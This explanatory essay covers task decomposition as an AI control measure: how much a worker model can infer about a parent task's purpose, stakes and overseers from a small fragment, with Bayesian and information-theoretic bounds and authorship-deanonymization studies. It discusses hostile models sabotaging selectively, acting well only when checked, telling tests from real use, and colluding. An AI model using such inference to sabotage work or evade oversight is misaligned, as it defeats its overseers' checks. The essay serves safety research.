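# Inferring a task's overall purpose from a small piece of it

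## What a small piece can reveal, and to whom

Workers who each see only a small part of a large task may not know what the whole task is for. That ignorance is usually a side effect of dividing the work, but some proposals for safe AI divide tasks partly to produce it. How reliable it is depends on how much a worker can infer about the whole from a single piece, which depends on what the worker already knows.

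The *worker* is the person or AI model that answers one subtask. Its *fragment* is everything it sees for that subtask, and the *parent task* is the larger task the fragment came from. The *overseer* is the person or system that sets the task and checks the answer.

### A tree of small questions

In a May 2018 talk, the non-profit research group Ought described a way of splitting tasks called *factored cognition*. A person receives a question in a "workspace" and can answer it, write notes, or ask sub-questions. Each sub-question goes to a different person in a new workspace, who can ask further sub-questions, so the questions form a tree and answers travel back up it. Ought suggested that each person work for only fifteen minutes. Only questions and answers pass between workspaces, so no unseen thinking builds up over time. Ought wanted every step written down so that machine-learning systems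 could later imitate the people.

In OpenAI's *Learning complex goals with iterated amplification* (2018), Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei used defending a computer network as their example. They split the task into considering attacks on the servers, attacks on the routers, and how the two might interact. At the lowest level, someone decides whether a single line in a log file looks suspicious.

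A task can be split much further. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) had a small language model play the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves disks between three pegs. For each move, they made several separate calls to the model, gave each call only the information that move required, and chose the move by a vote among the answers. The system solved the puzzle with twenty disks, which takes at least 1,048,575 moves, without making a mistake.

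An overseer might keep workers ignorant of a project's purpose in case a model has picked up a goal in training that conflicts with the overseer's. To sabotage the project, the model would need some idea of what the project is and which wrong answers would do damage. It would also need some idea of when someone is checking in order to behave well only at those times. Without either, it can still give bad answers, but only indiscriminately, so it will also give them on the overseer's test questions.

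Meyerson and colleagues also argue that a worker with a strictly limited view is easier to confine and audit, and that separate workers for each step would find it harder to collude. They measured errors in their experiment but did not test the safety argument. Ought also expected short questions and answers to eliminate one class of security vulnerabilities, and Christiano set numerical limits on how much a worker may read.

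A worker that cannot see a task's overall purpose cannot notice when a subtask has drifted away from it, and a well-meaning worker cannot refuse to help with a project it does not recognise as harmful. When builders of AI agents split tasks for practical reasons, they tend to keep the purpose available to the agent. *OneDayAgent* (2026), a system for long everyday requests, gives its language model a local objective at each step, but it also keeps the original request as the "global intent" and passes the accumulated state of the task to later steps.

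### What there is to infer

*Situational knowledge* is what a worker knows or can infer about the parent task, its stakes and its overseers. A worker can know about one of these without knowing about the others. Someone who has to judge the log line learns at once that somebody is defending computers, which is most of the parent task. The *stakes*, meaning what depends in the real world on the answer, are much less clear, because the log might come from a hospital under attack or from a training exercise with made-up data. The line might include the name of a company's server, which would be a clue to the overseers, or it might contain only a time and a number.

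What a small piece reveals about the worker's situation matters as well as what it reveals about the parent task. A worker that knows its answer is important and that nobody will check it already has a good part of what it needs for sabotage, even if it could not say what the project is. Conversely, a worker might identify the project exactly and still mistake a real emergency for a drill.

### Inference as updating

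Probability theory has a standard rule for learning from clues, Bayes' rule. The *prior* is the probability that a worker gives to some purpose before it reads the fragment. The *likelihood ratio* of a clue is the number of times likelier that clue is if the purpose is the true one than if it is not. The *posterior* is the probability after reading. The rule is simplest in odds, the chances for against the chances against:

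posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

Suppose a worker is given this fragment: "How many days passed between the end of washout and the first visit in arm B?", followed by two dates. Before reading it, the worker assigns a probability of 1 in 1,000 that the task's purpose is to check the results of a drug trial. In drug trials, "washout" is the period in which an earlier drug leaves the patient's body, and an "arm" is a group of patients who all get the same treatment. Assume that "washout" is 200 times more likely to appear in a fragment from a drug trial than in one from elsewhere, and "arm B" 50 times more likely.

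| Clues read so far | Odds, for a worker that knows the terms | Its probability | Probability, for a worker that does not |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 to 999 | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| "Washout" | 200 to 999 | 17% | 0.1% |
| "Washout" and "arm B" | 10,000 to 999 | 91% | 0.1% |

Both workers read the same sixteen words. For a worker that has never seen the terms used in their medical sense, each term is equally likely under any purpose. Its likelihood ratio is therefore 1, so reading it doesn't change the worker's estimate of the purpose. The worker can still count the days correctly, because the subtask doesn't require the medical knowledge that would reveal the purpose.

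The second multiplication is valid only if the clues are independent, meaning that once the purpose is fixed, seeing one clue doesn't make the other more likely. If many of the other possible purposes are trials of veterinary medicines, which use both terms, then "arm B" adds little to "washout" and the true posterior is lower than 91%. A worker that overlooks this will be overconfident, and even when 91% is correct, it will be wrong about one time in eleven.

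A *bit* is the information that halves the remaining possibilities, so twenty bits single out one in about a million. A clue that doubles the odds of a purpose provides one bit. "Washout" provides 7.6 bits and "arm B" 5.6, or about 13 together, while a purpose with a prior of 1 in 1,000 needs only about 10 to reach even odds. If the prior had been 1 in a million, the worker would have put the probability at only 1% after the same two clues. Rarer purposes are harder to detect, but each halving of the prior adds only about one bit to the evidence needed.

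Both halves of the example come up when people try to remove private details from requests. *Need to Know* (Huang, Cao and Yang, 2026) distinguishes an "inferential leak", where common knowledge is enough to work out the sensitive fact, from a "combination leak", where several clues, perhaps harmless individually, together narrow the possibilities to a small set.

### What pretraining supplies

A *pretrained model* is a language model that has learned to predict the next word, or piece of a word, from a very large body of text before anyone uses it for a particular task. A document about a drug trial continues to be about a drug trial, so a model that picks up on this will predict the rest of it better, even though its training doesn't explicitly target purposes. In effect, the model learns how likely particular words are in each kind of text, and which kinds of text go with which purposes.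 It also learns priors, which are estimates of how common each kind is.

Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, made the connection to Bayes' rule explicit. They argued that a model picks up a new task from a few examples in its input, with no further training, by inferring a hidden concept that the examples share, and that this ability emerges when training documents stay coherent over long stretches. They demonstrated it on a small artificial data set. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) points out that such arguments had come from toy domains and develops a Bayesian account for practical, large-scale settings.

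In *Beyond the Prompt in Large Language Models*, Jiao, Lai and colleagues (2026) use the term *latent task identifiability* for a model's capacity to infer the hidden task from the input alone. In their example, "Albert Einstein was" could continue with "German", "a physicist" or "wise", depending on whether the hidden task is to state a nationality, a profession or a character trait. They define the *ambiguity* of an input as 1 minus the posterior probability of the most likely task, and prove that adding context lowers ambiguity on average, though a particular addition can raise it. If the worker in the drug-trial example started with a thousand equally likely purposes, ambiguity would fall from 99.9% to 83% after one clue and to 9% after two.

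They also prove that the trained model's output differs from what would be right if the most likely task were certain by at most the ambiguity plus an error left over from training. So when ambiguity is low, a well-trained model acts almost as if someone had told it the task, whether or not it ever states the task. The proof concerns an extremely wide one-layer network, whose width grows as the vocabulary size raised to a power greater than the length of the text, so it describes an ideal learner more than any real model.

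This theory doesn't fully fit the problem of fragments, because the hidden task in the Einstein example is the immediate job of working out what to write next. A request to multiply 3,417 by 286 is almost unambiguous in that sense, yet it reveals very little about why anyone wants the product. The same mathematics applies to the parent task, which also influences which fragments turn up, but how clear the subtask is doesn't indicate how clear the parent task is. An overseer wants low ambiguity about the subtask and high ambiguity about everything above it.

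In 2018, Ought's speakers had human workers in mind and hoped that such a system could eventually do without most of people's factual knowledge. In their published notes, they suggest in passing that one could also pretrain the machine that imitates these workers to predict natural language. Such pretraining gives the worker the table of likelihoods.

### Length and information

Capping a fragment's length limits how much it can reveal, but even a short fragment can reveal a lot. One word from a vocabulary of 50,000 can carry up to 15.6 bits, and two words up to 31, enough in principle to pick out one purpose in a billion. Longer fragments don't always reveal more. A request to multiply two 200-digit numbers contains more than 1,300 bits of digits but hardly any information about its purpose, unless one of the numbers is well known.

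Ought's design shows how little a fragment can reveal. Its workers can pass around *pointers*, which are references to material too long to write out in a question. Sometimes a worker only has to apply the instruction behind one pointer to every item behind another, without knowing what either contains. As long as the worker leaves the pointers closed, that fragment reveals almost nothing about its parent task, while the log line, which is also one sentence long, reveals most of its own.

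The quantity that matters is *mutual information*, which measures how much, on average, reading the input reduces uncertainty about the task. Mguni, Ma and Wang (2026), in *On the Limits of Prompt-Conditioned Language Models as General-Purpose Solvers*, use it to show why users sometimes fail to get what they want from a model. If the mutual information is zero, the reader can infer nothing about the task; if it equals the whole initial uncertainty, the input reveals the task completely. In between, for a number K of equally likely tasks and an input that carries at most B bits about them, any reader whatever guesses wrong with a probability of at least

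1 − (B + 1) / log₂ K

If there are a million possible tasks and the piece gives 5 bits of information about which one it belongs to, a reader will guess wrong at least 70% of the time, regardless of knowledge or computing power. Mguni and colleagues regard this limit as a defect of language as an interface. For an overseer who wants to keep a worker from knowing the overall task, it is the best kind of guarantee, because it doesn't depend on the worker's ability.

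However, this guarantee covers only exact identification of the task, and with a million tasks it guarantees nothing once the mutual information reaches about 19 bits. A worker may need only a rough category, and with eight categories the limit is 2 bits. For a yes-or-no question, such as whether anything important depends on the answer, the formula provides no guarantee at any level of mutual information. Mutual information is also an average, so a scheme with a low average can still occasionally produce a fragment that reveals the whole task.

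Removing the parts that look most sensitive doesn't help much either. *Ask Without Telling* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a health authority that asks a model to divide scarce medical supplies among hospitals, with every name and quantity blanked out. The request still suggests a public-health emergency. Across 100 tasks with such details blanked out, a large model's first guess at the setting or the requested operation was right 93% to 99% of the time, almost the same as for the unaltered requests. Those were whole tasks, and a fragment would presumably reveal less about its origin. But the result shows that the revealing information is in the ordinary nouns and verbs that the model needs in order to help.

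Small clues can also reveal more when combined. *Network-Level Prompt and Trait Leakage in Local Research Agents* (Jeong, Teymoorianfard and colleagues, 2025) tests what an internet provider could infer from which sites an AI research agent visits and when, without seeing the user's request or the content of any page. The researchers trained an inference model on example requests paired with the visits that followed. By their own measure of similarity, the model recovered over 73% of the functional and subject-matter content of new requests. From several sessions by the same user, it also recovered up to 19 of 32 personal traits.

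An agent in that study visited 70 to 140 sites for each request. If each of 100 visits contributed an independent fifth of a bit, the total would be 20 bits, enough to single out one request in a million. A worker that remembers its earlier fragments can combine clues just as the provider can. Ought's tree avoids this by giving each workspace to a different person, but a single model that carries notes from one subtask to the next accumulates the clues. An *input limit* meant to keep a worker ignorant of the overall purpose therefore has to cap both the number of different fragments it sees and the size of each.

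## The original proposal: workers limited to very short inputs

Paul Christiano proposed limiting how much a worker may read in order to protect the worker. He included keeping the worker ignorant of the parent task only as a mathematical condition in his argument. He made the proposal for *iterated amplification*, the training method behind the network-defence example. In this method, a person works on a task with AI assistants, developers train a model to imitate the whole team, and copies of that model become the assistants in the next round, so anything that could mislead the person can then mislead every copy.

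William Saunders (2018), in *Understanding Iterated Distillation and Amplification*, found two different descriptions of this person in Christiano's writing. A *high-bandwidth overseer* has between fifteen minutes and a day to handle a request in ordinary language, and reads as much of the material as time allows. A *low-bandwidth overseer* accepts only inputs from a fixed, finite set, whether the input is the original question or an answer to a sub-question. (Saunders's "overseer" is a worker, because it answers one subtask.) Saunders had assumed high bandwidth, but after reading Christiano's "Universality and security amplification", he concluded that the proposal was meant for low bandwidth.

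### Attacks that work on every copy

Christiano calls a worker *corrigible* if it cooperates with whoever it is talking to, which includes being honest, volunteering useful information and following instructions. An *attack* is a series of messages that makes the worker stop cooperating. Saunders mentions misleading philosophical arguments and blackmail as possible attacks.

If copies of a worker make only occasional, independent mistakes, an overseer can give several of them the same job and take a vote, as Meyerson and colleagues did with the Towers of Hanoi. Voting doesn't protect against an attack, because an argument that persuades one copy to sabotage the project will persuade ten identical copies, and the first one persuaded can pass the argument on to others. Christiano therefore looked for a way to combine workers into a group that is harder to attack than any of its members, and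 called this *security amplification*.

Christiano planned to have a group of workers answer complex questions without showing any of them a complex question. Suppose that there is some measure of complexity, k, and that the simplest attack on a single worker has complexity kᴬ. The group splits each question into simpler ones until it reaches basic questions, of complexity k⁰, that nobody can split further. If k⁰ is lower than kᴬ, the group can break up any input as complex as an attack before a worker reads it. Corrupting the group then takes a more complex attack than corrupting one worker. Developers can train a model to imitate the group, then build a new group out of copies of that model, which would take a still more complex attack to corrupt. Christiano hoped that after enough rounds any attack would be too complex for anyone to find.

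### Complexity as improbability

For this to work, splitting has to lower complexity, so Christiano needed a definition. He imagined a well-meaning person choosing questions at random by a mixture of methods. Sometimes this person types random characters, and sometimes he asks about an event in his own life. Half the time he picks a random question, imagines someone answering it, and takes one of the sub-questions that come up along the way. If µ(Q) is the probability that the whole procedure produces the question Q, its complexity is

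k(Q) = −log µ(Q)

With logarithms to base 2, complexity is measured in bits, so a question that turns up once in a million draws has a complexity of about 20 bits. Length affects complexity only indirectly. "What day is it?" has eleven letters, but a string of eleven random letters is far more complex.

Under this definition, an attack of complexity k turns up about once in 2ᵏ random draws, so k also measures how long a random search would take to find it. Christiano was sure a better definition existed and presented this one as a starting point.

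### When a fragment is simpler than its parent

A fragment Q′ of a parent task Q is simpler than Q if the random questioner is more likely to produce Q′ than Q, that is, if µ(Q′) > µ(Q).

Suppose that answering any question involves N sub-questions, and that Q₁, Q₂ and so on are all the questions that have Q′ among theirs. To arrive at Q′ by way of Q₁, the questioner must choose the sub-question method (probability ½), draw Q₁ (probability µ(Q₁)) and then pick Q′ from the N sub-questions (probability 1/N). Multiplying these gives µ(Q₁)/2N. The same product applies to every other possible parent, and the questioner might also hit on Q′ directly, so

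µ(Q′) > Σµ(Qi) / 2N

The fragment is therefore certain to be simpler than its parent if the right-hand side is at least µ(Q), which is the same as

µ(Q) / Σµ(Qi) ≤ 1 / 2N

The left-hand side is the real parent's share of the total probability of all possible parents. By Bayes' rule, it is also the probability that an ideal guesser with prior µ would assign to the real parent after reading the fragment. So complexity is certain to fall if nobody can guess any parent from the fragment with a probability above 1/(2N). With 16 sub-questions per question, the threshold is 1 in 32, so the fragment has to leave out at least 5 bits of the information that would identify its parent.

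The size of the drop follows from the same inequality. If p is the probability of guessing the parent, the fragment is simpler by more than

log₂(1/p) − log₂(2N) bits

Christiano's example of a suitable fragment is "when did [a] happen?", where [a] is an event. Somebody might need the date to find out whether the event helped cause the Great Depression or resulted from the Spanish flu, or for many other reasons. If the fragment has a thousand equally likely parent questions, each with 16 sub-questions, it is about 5 bits simpler than its parent, so the random questioner is over thirty times more likely to produce the fragment than the parent.

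Now consider an invented fragment: "Did towns with more deaths from the Spanish flu have more bank failures in 1930?" Almost the only reason to ask this is to find out whether the flu contributed to the Depression. If a reader can guess that purpose with 80% probability, the inequality no longer guarantees that the fragment is simpler than the question it came from, and the fragment could be up to 4.7 bits more complex. That seems plausible, since the question about bank failures is stranger than the one about the Depression.

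The condition is sufficient but not necessary. The inequality counts only the cases where Q′ arises from a parent, and a simple question may be common for other reasons. For example, people often ask to hear a joke for its own sake. If this request were a sub-question of only one larger question, such as whether a program has a sense of humour, a worker who knew it was handling a fragment could identify the parent with certainty, yet the request would still be far simpler than its parent. Christiano also points out that the condition is easier to meet when the parent tasks are varied, because each fragment then has more possible origins.

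Even a fragment that satisfies the condition can reveal its general purpose. "Did this patient in arm B complete washout?" might come up in answering thousands of different questions, none with a probability above 1 in 32, but all about drug trials. The worker could tell that the project involved a drug trial, even though it could not identify the parent task. The condition also depends on the probabilities in µ, and a worker may have information that µ doesn't reflect. If it knows that its overseer has only three projects, it can begin with a probability of about 1 in 3 for each.

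### From 10⁸ inputs to 10³⁰

To estimate which questions would be safe, Christiano considered how many a team could try. At one question every thirty seconds, forty hours a week, one person produces about 200,000 in a year, and ten people produce 2 million. He suspected that people deliberately looking for attacks would find them 10 to 1,000 times as often as people drawing questions at random. A year's search by ten people would then be equivalent to between 20 million and 2 billion random draws.

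From this he judged that testing whether 100 million random questions contain an attack would be easy, and he would have been surprised if the search found one that worked on a careful person. He felt "pretty safe" relying on 10⁸ questions and "pretty unsafe" with 10³⁰, and was unsure where in between attacks would start to appear. These are intuitions about people, and he did not report running the search.

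Saunders treated the two numbers as sizes for the set of inputs a worker may receive, and converted each to bits by taking its base-2 logarithm.

| Unit | 10⁸ possible inputs | 10³⁰ possible inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Bits | 27 | 100 |
| Pixels in 16 shades of grey | 6 | 24 |
| Words of typical English | 10 | 38 |
| Words in any combination, from a vocabulary of 10,000 | 2 | 7 |
| Lowercase letters in any order | 5 | 20 |

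The two rows for words differ because ordinary English is predictable. A word chosen freely from a vocabulary of 10,000 carries about 13 bits, while Saunders's figure for typical text works out to 2.6 bits per word. That estimate is low even for everyday prose. A technical term such as "washout" uses much more of the allowance.

Even the limit that Christiano considered safe, 100 million possible fragments, allows about seven more bits than the twenty needed to single out one purpose in a million. By the formula of Mguni and colleagues, a much smaller set of inputs would keep a worker from reliably identifying the purpose, whatever the inputs were. A set of 100 million doesn't guarantee this, because an overseer could, even through carelessness, use a different fragment for every purpose. Hiding the purpose therefore depends on which fragments the overseer chooses.

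Christiano's suggestion for that choice, a worker that can respond only to the billion most common questions, helps up to a point because common questions tend to belong to many parent tasks. The limit should hide an unusual project better than a common one. People defend computer networks all the time, so "Is this log line suspicious?" could easily be among the billion, even though it reveals most of its parent task.

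Because the set of permitted inputs is finite, Saunders points out, someone could give the worker every input in advance and store the answers in a lookup table. At 200,000 questions a year, filling in a table of 10⁸ entries would take one person 500 years, or 500 people one year. A table of 10³⁰ entries would be infeasible to fill. Saunders meant this mainly as a test of whether the proposal could work at all. Anyone who doubts that a vast number of table lookups could accomplish some task should also doubt that low-bandwidth workers could.

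The table would have some advantages for an overseer who distrusts the worker. Evan Hubinger, writing as evhub (2019), observed in *Towards a mechanistic understanding of corrigibility* that testing can verify how a model behaves only if it covers every input, and that otherwise one has to look inside the model. A table of 10⁸ entries is small enough for a well-funded overseer to test completely. It also keeps no record of earlier fragments, and it gives the same answer whether or not anyone is watching. But whoever filled it in could draw on everything they knew when reading each fragment. A hostile model could have given good answers everywhere except in the entries about drug trials, and the overseer would have to check those entries to find out.

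### Keeping attacks out or keeping the worker ignorant

An input limit can keep attacks out or keep the worker from knowing what it is working on. Christiano argued for a limit to keep attacks out. He imagined the worker as a thoughtful futurist or AI researcher who wanted to help and had learned about every danger he could think of. If such a person realises that a question about dates is really about the Great Depression, that does no harm and may improve the answer.

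A pretrained model might already be hostile, in which case it only needs to find out where a wrong answer would do damage, and nobody has to corrupt it with a clever argument first. Christiano's definitions cover such a worker: if it cooperates until it reads a fragment that reveals an opportunity to do damage, that fragment counts as an attack. But the fragment might be an ordinary question about a hospital's server. In that case kᴬ is lower than k⁰ and the basic questions are no longer safe. Splitting them further can't solve this, because they are assumed to be the most basic questions available.

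The search for attacks also reveals less about a hostile model than about a helpful person. It relies on the worker reacting to a test question as it would to a real one, and a hostile model that can tell them apart has a reason to react differently. Christiano wrote that security amplification would remove only the vulnerabilities that came from the human, and that developers would have to deal separately with any that the learning process introduced.

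One of his own examples closely resembles the problem of inferring a whole from a part. He imagines a worker that fails whenever it thinks of a certain phrase. Revealing the phrase one letter at a time might not help, because after seeing part of it the worker could think of the rest and fail. Dividing the input offers little protection if the worker can complete it from memory. A pretrained model has learned to complete texts, so it would presumably be more vulnerable than a person.

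### Handling material without looking at it

Christiano's proposed solution was to have workers manipulate material they haven't read, using a procedure he called *meta-execution*. Workers exchange messages made up of text and pointers. The pointers are like those in Ought's design, and appear in the text as placeholders such as [x]. A worker at first sees only one message. It can open a pointer, create a new worker, send a worker a question, or reply. Ought's *A taxonomy of approaches to capability amplification* gives the example of sorting a list of a million items, which is far too long for one worker's input.

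In the example of the dangerous phrase, the worker would get a message such as "the sentence with list of words [x]". Each word would have its own worker, who has seen that word and can answer questions about it. The one in charge might learn from these workers that the sentence asserts that [x] has the property [y]. They might then open [y] and find that it means not having the property [z], and that [z] means doing [w] at the moment. The group would come to understand the sentence without any member having read all of it.

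The same technique can conceal a purpose. The worker who receives "when did [a] happen?" can leave [a] closed and send it to a colleague who looks up dates. The colleague opens it, finds "the Spanish flu" and reports a year without knowing why it is needed. Another worker gets two years and reports which is earlier. Only the worker who split the original question knows that it was about the Depression.

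Meta-execution also makes it possible to control what workers remember. The system keeps a copy of each worker from before it answers a question, as well as the version that remembers answering. If the next fragment always goes to the earlier copy, the worker can't accumulate clues the way the internet provider did in the study by Jeong and colleagues.

Meta-execution has a serious weakness against a hostile worker, though, because workers decide for themselves which pointers to open. Christiano suggested limiting the whole computation to perhaps a billion operations, with each message a worker looks at counting as one. That limits the total computation but would hardly stop a curious worker from opening the few messages that explain its task. The freedom to choose pointers is useful when workers are well-meaning, but an overseer who distrusts them would have to lock the pointers and decide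 beforehand what each subtask requires, which takes a good understanding of the subtask.

Saunders quotes an experiment of Christiano's that gives some reason for optimism that workers who see so little can do difficult tasks. Christiano played three rounds of a game in which two debaters try to convince a judge of what a picture shows. One might call it a cat because it has pointed ears, and defend that by claiming that two lines at the edge of the left ear meet at 60 degrees. The claims get simpler until the debaters disagree about a single pixel, which the judge may then look at. Christiano believed that the honest debater could win quite easily, and that a tree of workers could therefore classify pictures by following the same steps in reverse. A worker who sees only one pixel learns nothing about cats from its shade of grey, but workers further up the tree have to deal with claims about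 ears.

### What workers lose with small inputs

Other tasks suffer more from being divided. Christiano's example is translation, which he credits to Wei Dai, a frequent critic of his proposals. Someone who has learned to translate from many examples may be unable to explain how they do it, and they need the sentence in front of them. If no translator is allowed to see the whole French sentence [x], the translation will be worse. Christiano accepted this. He expected that after enough rounds the system might know no French at all and could only recommend consulting a dictionary. He thought that could be acceptable, as long as the system learned to use dictionaries, human experts and other outside sources safely.

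In *Can corrigibility be learned safely?*, Wei Dai (2018) replied that the workers would lose much more than French. People also use knowledge they can't articulate to work out what a request means, imagine what the requester would want, and weigh considerations. If they can use that knowledge only when they see the whole task, a system whose workers each see only a small piece can't use it. Dai expected such a system to take requests too literally and overlook ambiguities. He also didn't think outside experts would solve the problem, because an expert who considers large pieces is open to attack, and one who considers only small pieces can't pass on the knowledge the system lacks.

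In the discussion that followed, Dai compared such workers to "human transistors", carrying out a computation that somebody could just as well program into a computer. Christiano gave two reasons for using them anyway. First, someone might know how to write a program that works but is far too slow, and iterated amplification could turn it into something fast enough to compete. Second, even people who see very little can express much more than a program written by hand. He agreed that a small core of basic questions wouldn't be enough to detect ambiguities reliably, but hoped the system would develop this ability as it grew. He called Dai's objection reasonable but not decisive.

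Dai's objection concerned competence, but it also bears on whether the worker stays ignorant of the task's purpose. The knowledge that a translator can't put into words resembles the knowledge that lets a model recognise a drug trial. If small inputs made all such knowledge unusable, the worker would be ignorant as well as incompetent. However, recognising a subject usually takes less information than doing the work. The word "washout" alone is strong evidence of a drug trial, but nobody can translate a sentence from one word of it. As an overseer tightens the limit, the worker may become useless at some tasks well before it stops recognising what they are for.

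Workers with a narrow view can also cause harm together without any of them intending it. Christiano describes a system that asks what the user wants, receives a representation of the user's values, and then asks which behaviour is best according to those values. Each step looks innocent, but the system is then committed to pursuing a representation that may be wrong, possibly against the user's attempts to correct it. A critic who responded to Christiano's public request for criticisms also added that workers following simple instructions can together run almost any program, including one that an attacker has hidden in the input. The critic credited Saunders with observing that showing each worker less may make it harder for the system to detect such an input.

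Christiano first described security amplification by meta-execution in an October 2016 essay. In a note he added later, he wrote that he still considered the general approach plausible but that meta-execution clearly couldn't work on its own. Saunders also became more nervous about the whole proposal once he understood that it relied on low bandwidth.

In an exchange with Dai, Hubinger thought that low-bandwidth workers were unlikely to be competitive with AI systems developed without that restriction. He preferred to handle strange inputs with some form of filtering. Dai recalled that Christiano was still evenly divided between high and low bandwidth when he last discussed the matter.

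A commenter on Dai's post wondered whether any input limit between the extremes would leave workers both safe enough and competent enough. If the worker is well-meaning, an overseer can look for such a limit by raising it until attacks begin to appear. If the worker is hostile, the limit must also be too low for the worker to recognise what is at stake, and for common purposes a single word may be enough to reveal that.

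## Naming the person behind a text

A model working on a fragment of a project may recognise who is running it even if it can't tell what the project is for. People who write a fragment in their own words leave traces of their habits and interests in it, and the model's training data includes much of what some of them have published. Once the model has a name, it can use what it learned about that person in training to infer what they are likely to be working on.

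Identifying one person among eight billion takes 33 bits of information if all are equally likely. At Saunders's figure of 2.6 bits per word for typical English, thirteen words carry that much. Most of that information concerns what the sentence is about, however, and only experiments can show how much helps identify the author.

### 125 unpublished words

In April 2026, the journalist Kelsey Piper asked Anthropic's newly released model, Claude Opus 4.7, who had written 125 words from an unpublished draft about watching another country's political television. The model named Piper, as she recounts in The Argument's *I can never talk to an AI anonymously again*. She had used a mode meant to keep her account details out of the conversation. She got the same answer through the model's programming interface, and so did a friend on his own computer. OpenAI's ChatGPT and Google's Gemini each guessed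 a different well-known writer.

The opening of a political column rules out many possible authors, so Piper also tried texts less like her usual work. Opus 4.7 identified her as the author of a school progress report, a film review and a college application essay from fifteen years earlier. It needed about 500 words of a fantasy novel to identify her. A week before, the previous version, Opus 4.6, had firmly attributed the film review to someone else.

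Other journalists repeated the test. Semafor's *AI tools are making online anonymity increasingly difficult* (2026) reports that the model identified Tom Chivers from a segment of his 2019 book, which is weaker evidence because the book may have been in the model's training data. Marginal Revolution's *Will AI end anonymity?* quotes Megan McArdle, who gave the model shorter and shorter passages of her unpublished writing to see how much it needed to identify her. It took 1,441 words of a romance novel she started almost 20 years earlier and 1,132 words of a more recent science fiction novel. For a eulogy she gave for her mother, 124 words were enough, even after she removed some of the most specific biographical details.

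Piper's test sometimes failed. One of her readers ran it and at first got only the names of other writers, most of them from a list in the reader's account settings. After the reader deleted the list, the model repeatedly named Piper. At least one person who tried the test on their own writing found that it worked only when the writing was about subjects people already associated with them.

The model did not exactly identify Piper's friends who publish little under their own names. But when she gave it messages that one of them had posted in a private chat group, it guessed two other members of the group, one of whom was Piper. She thinks friends pick up each other's writing habits. A worker could still learn from a wrong guess of this kind which circle its overseer belongs to.

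The models' explanations were often nonsense. ChatGPT, which also recognised the application essay, wrote that its author would clearly go on to explain complex policy ideas for a living. Piper suspects that such reasons are made up, generated after the name. If so, an overseer can't rely on those explanations to find out which clues to remove.

### One text and no list of candidates

Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author*, measured how well models can name a text's author, using 18,677 texts. They gave a model one text at a time and told it to list the clues it noticed, name the author and state its confidence. The model had no internet access, no list of candidates and no samples of anyone's writing. They ran nearly all the tests through programming interfaces because, in an early trial, a coding tool had quoted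 the account holder's email address when it named that person as an author.

The largest set came from the 2020 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), which keeps its reviewers anonymous. It contained 15,136 reviews by 3,342 people. One of the researchers had helped chair the conference, and only he had access to the reviews. Nobody had published the reviews or their writers' names, so a model could not have memorised who wrote each one.

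| Texts | Number | Claude Fable 5.2 | Claude Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICML 2020 reviews | 15,136 | 55.5% | 48.8% |
| Confidential reviews by six other researchers | 398 | 56.0% | 41.2% |
| Recent papers on language processing | 120 | 46.2% | 34.7% |
| Recent stories and novel excerpts | 206 | 32.0% | 19.9% |
| Recent Reddit comments | 1,258 | 31.1% | 16.8% |
| Recent signed reviews from scientific journals | 1,559 | 21.4% | 15.2% |

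Anthropic released the two models less than two months apart, in September and November 2026. For the ICML reviews, the researchers accepted abbreviated first names and missing middle names. If they had required exact matches, Fable 5.2 would have scored 50.2%. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, a Chinese model that anyone can download, named only 5.4% of the reviewers.

All the texts marked "recent" date from after the release of Opus 5.5, so that model can't have seen them in training. Fable 5.2 came out shortly after the researchers finished collecting the texts. Its stated knowledge cutoff is June 2026, but developers sometimes use newer material in the later stages of training, so the evidence from Opus 5.5 and from the confidential reviews is cleaner.

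For papers, the researchers removed the names, affiliations, acknowledgements and bibliography, and counted any co-author as a correct answer, which makes papers easier to attribute than texts with one author. For Reddit comments, the model had to give the exact username. Each comment contained at least 200 words of the user's own text, and the researchers left out any that mentioned the username or linked to a personal page. Fable 5.2 identified the writer of 2% of comments by people who had not posted in the same forum during an earlier twelve-month period, 13% of those by people with up to 50 posts, and 69% of those by people with more than 500. It was right about 79% of comments in a C++ programming forum and 13% in a forum for questions about anthropology.

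A list of candidates makes the task much easier. For 2,000 of the ICML reviews, the researchers gave Fable 5.2 the 3,672 names on the conference's public reviewer list, and its accuracy rose from 55% to 76%. Some reviewers had kept their names off the list, so the highest possible score was 84%, and the model found about nine in ten of the reviewers it could have. Picking one person from 3,672 takes about 12 bits of information, compared with 33 for the world's population. A worker that knows which company or research group it is working for would have a similar advantage, and its list would probably be shorter.

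In the main experiment of *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026), an AI agent could search the web and received a summary of everything a person had posted on the technology forum Hacker News, with direct identifiers removed. It identified 226 of 338 people and named the wrong person for 25. All 338 had linked to their professional profiles, so they were probably easier to find than most people. The results of Desai and colleagues apply more closely to a worker that has only a single fragment and its own memory.

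### How much text it takes

Longer texts are easier to attribute. Fable 5.2 identified who wrote 13.8% of the stories under 500 words (4 of 29) and 43.3% of those over 4,000 (13 of 30). These were different stories by different people, so differences in the writers' fame may explain some of the gap. McArdle's test avoids that problem because she shortened passages by one author until the model failed. Fable 5.2 also identified who wrote 68% of the ordinary confidential reviews but only 31% of the meta-reviews, which are much shorter. That comparison is also imperfect because only two people wrote the meta-reviews.

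The subject alone can give an author away. Desai and colleagues tested this with Opus 5.5 on 34 papers that appeared to be entirely human-written:

| What the model received | What it had to name | It named an author of the paper |
|---|---|---|
| Five keywords | Two people who work on the topic | 12% |
| Title and abstract | Two people who work on the topic | 53% |
| Full text | Two likely authors | 76% |

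In the first two conditions, the prompt told the model that the question was not who wrote the paper. The rise from 53% to 76% therefore reflects both more text and a different question. A model that had to guess who wrote an abstract might do better than 53%. The full text also included citations, and authors often cite themselves.

For an overseer, the lower figures are more worrying. Five keywords are about as long as a short fragment and contain no personal style, yet they were enough for the model to name an author for four of the 34 papers. With a title and abstract, the model named an author more than half the time without trying to.

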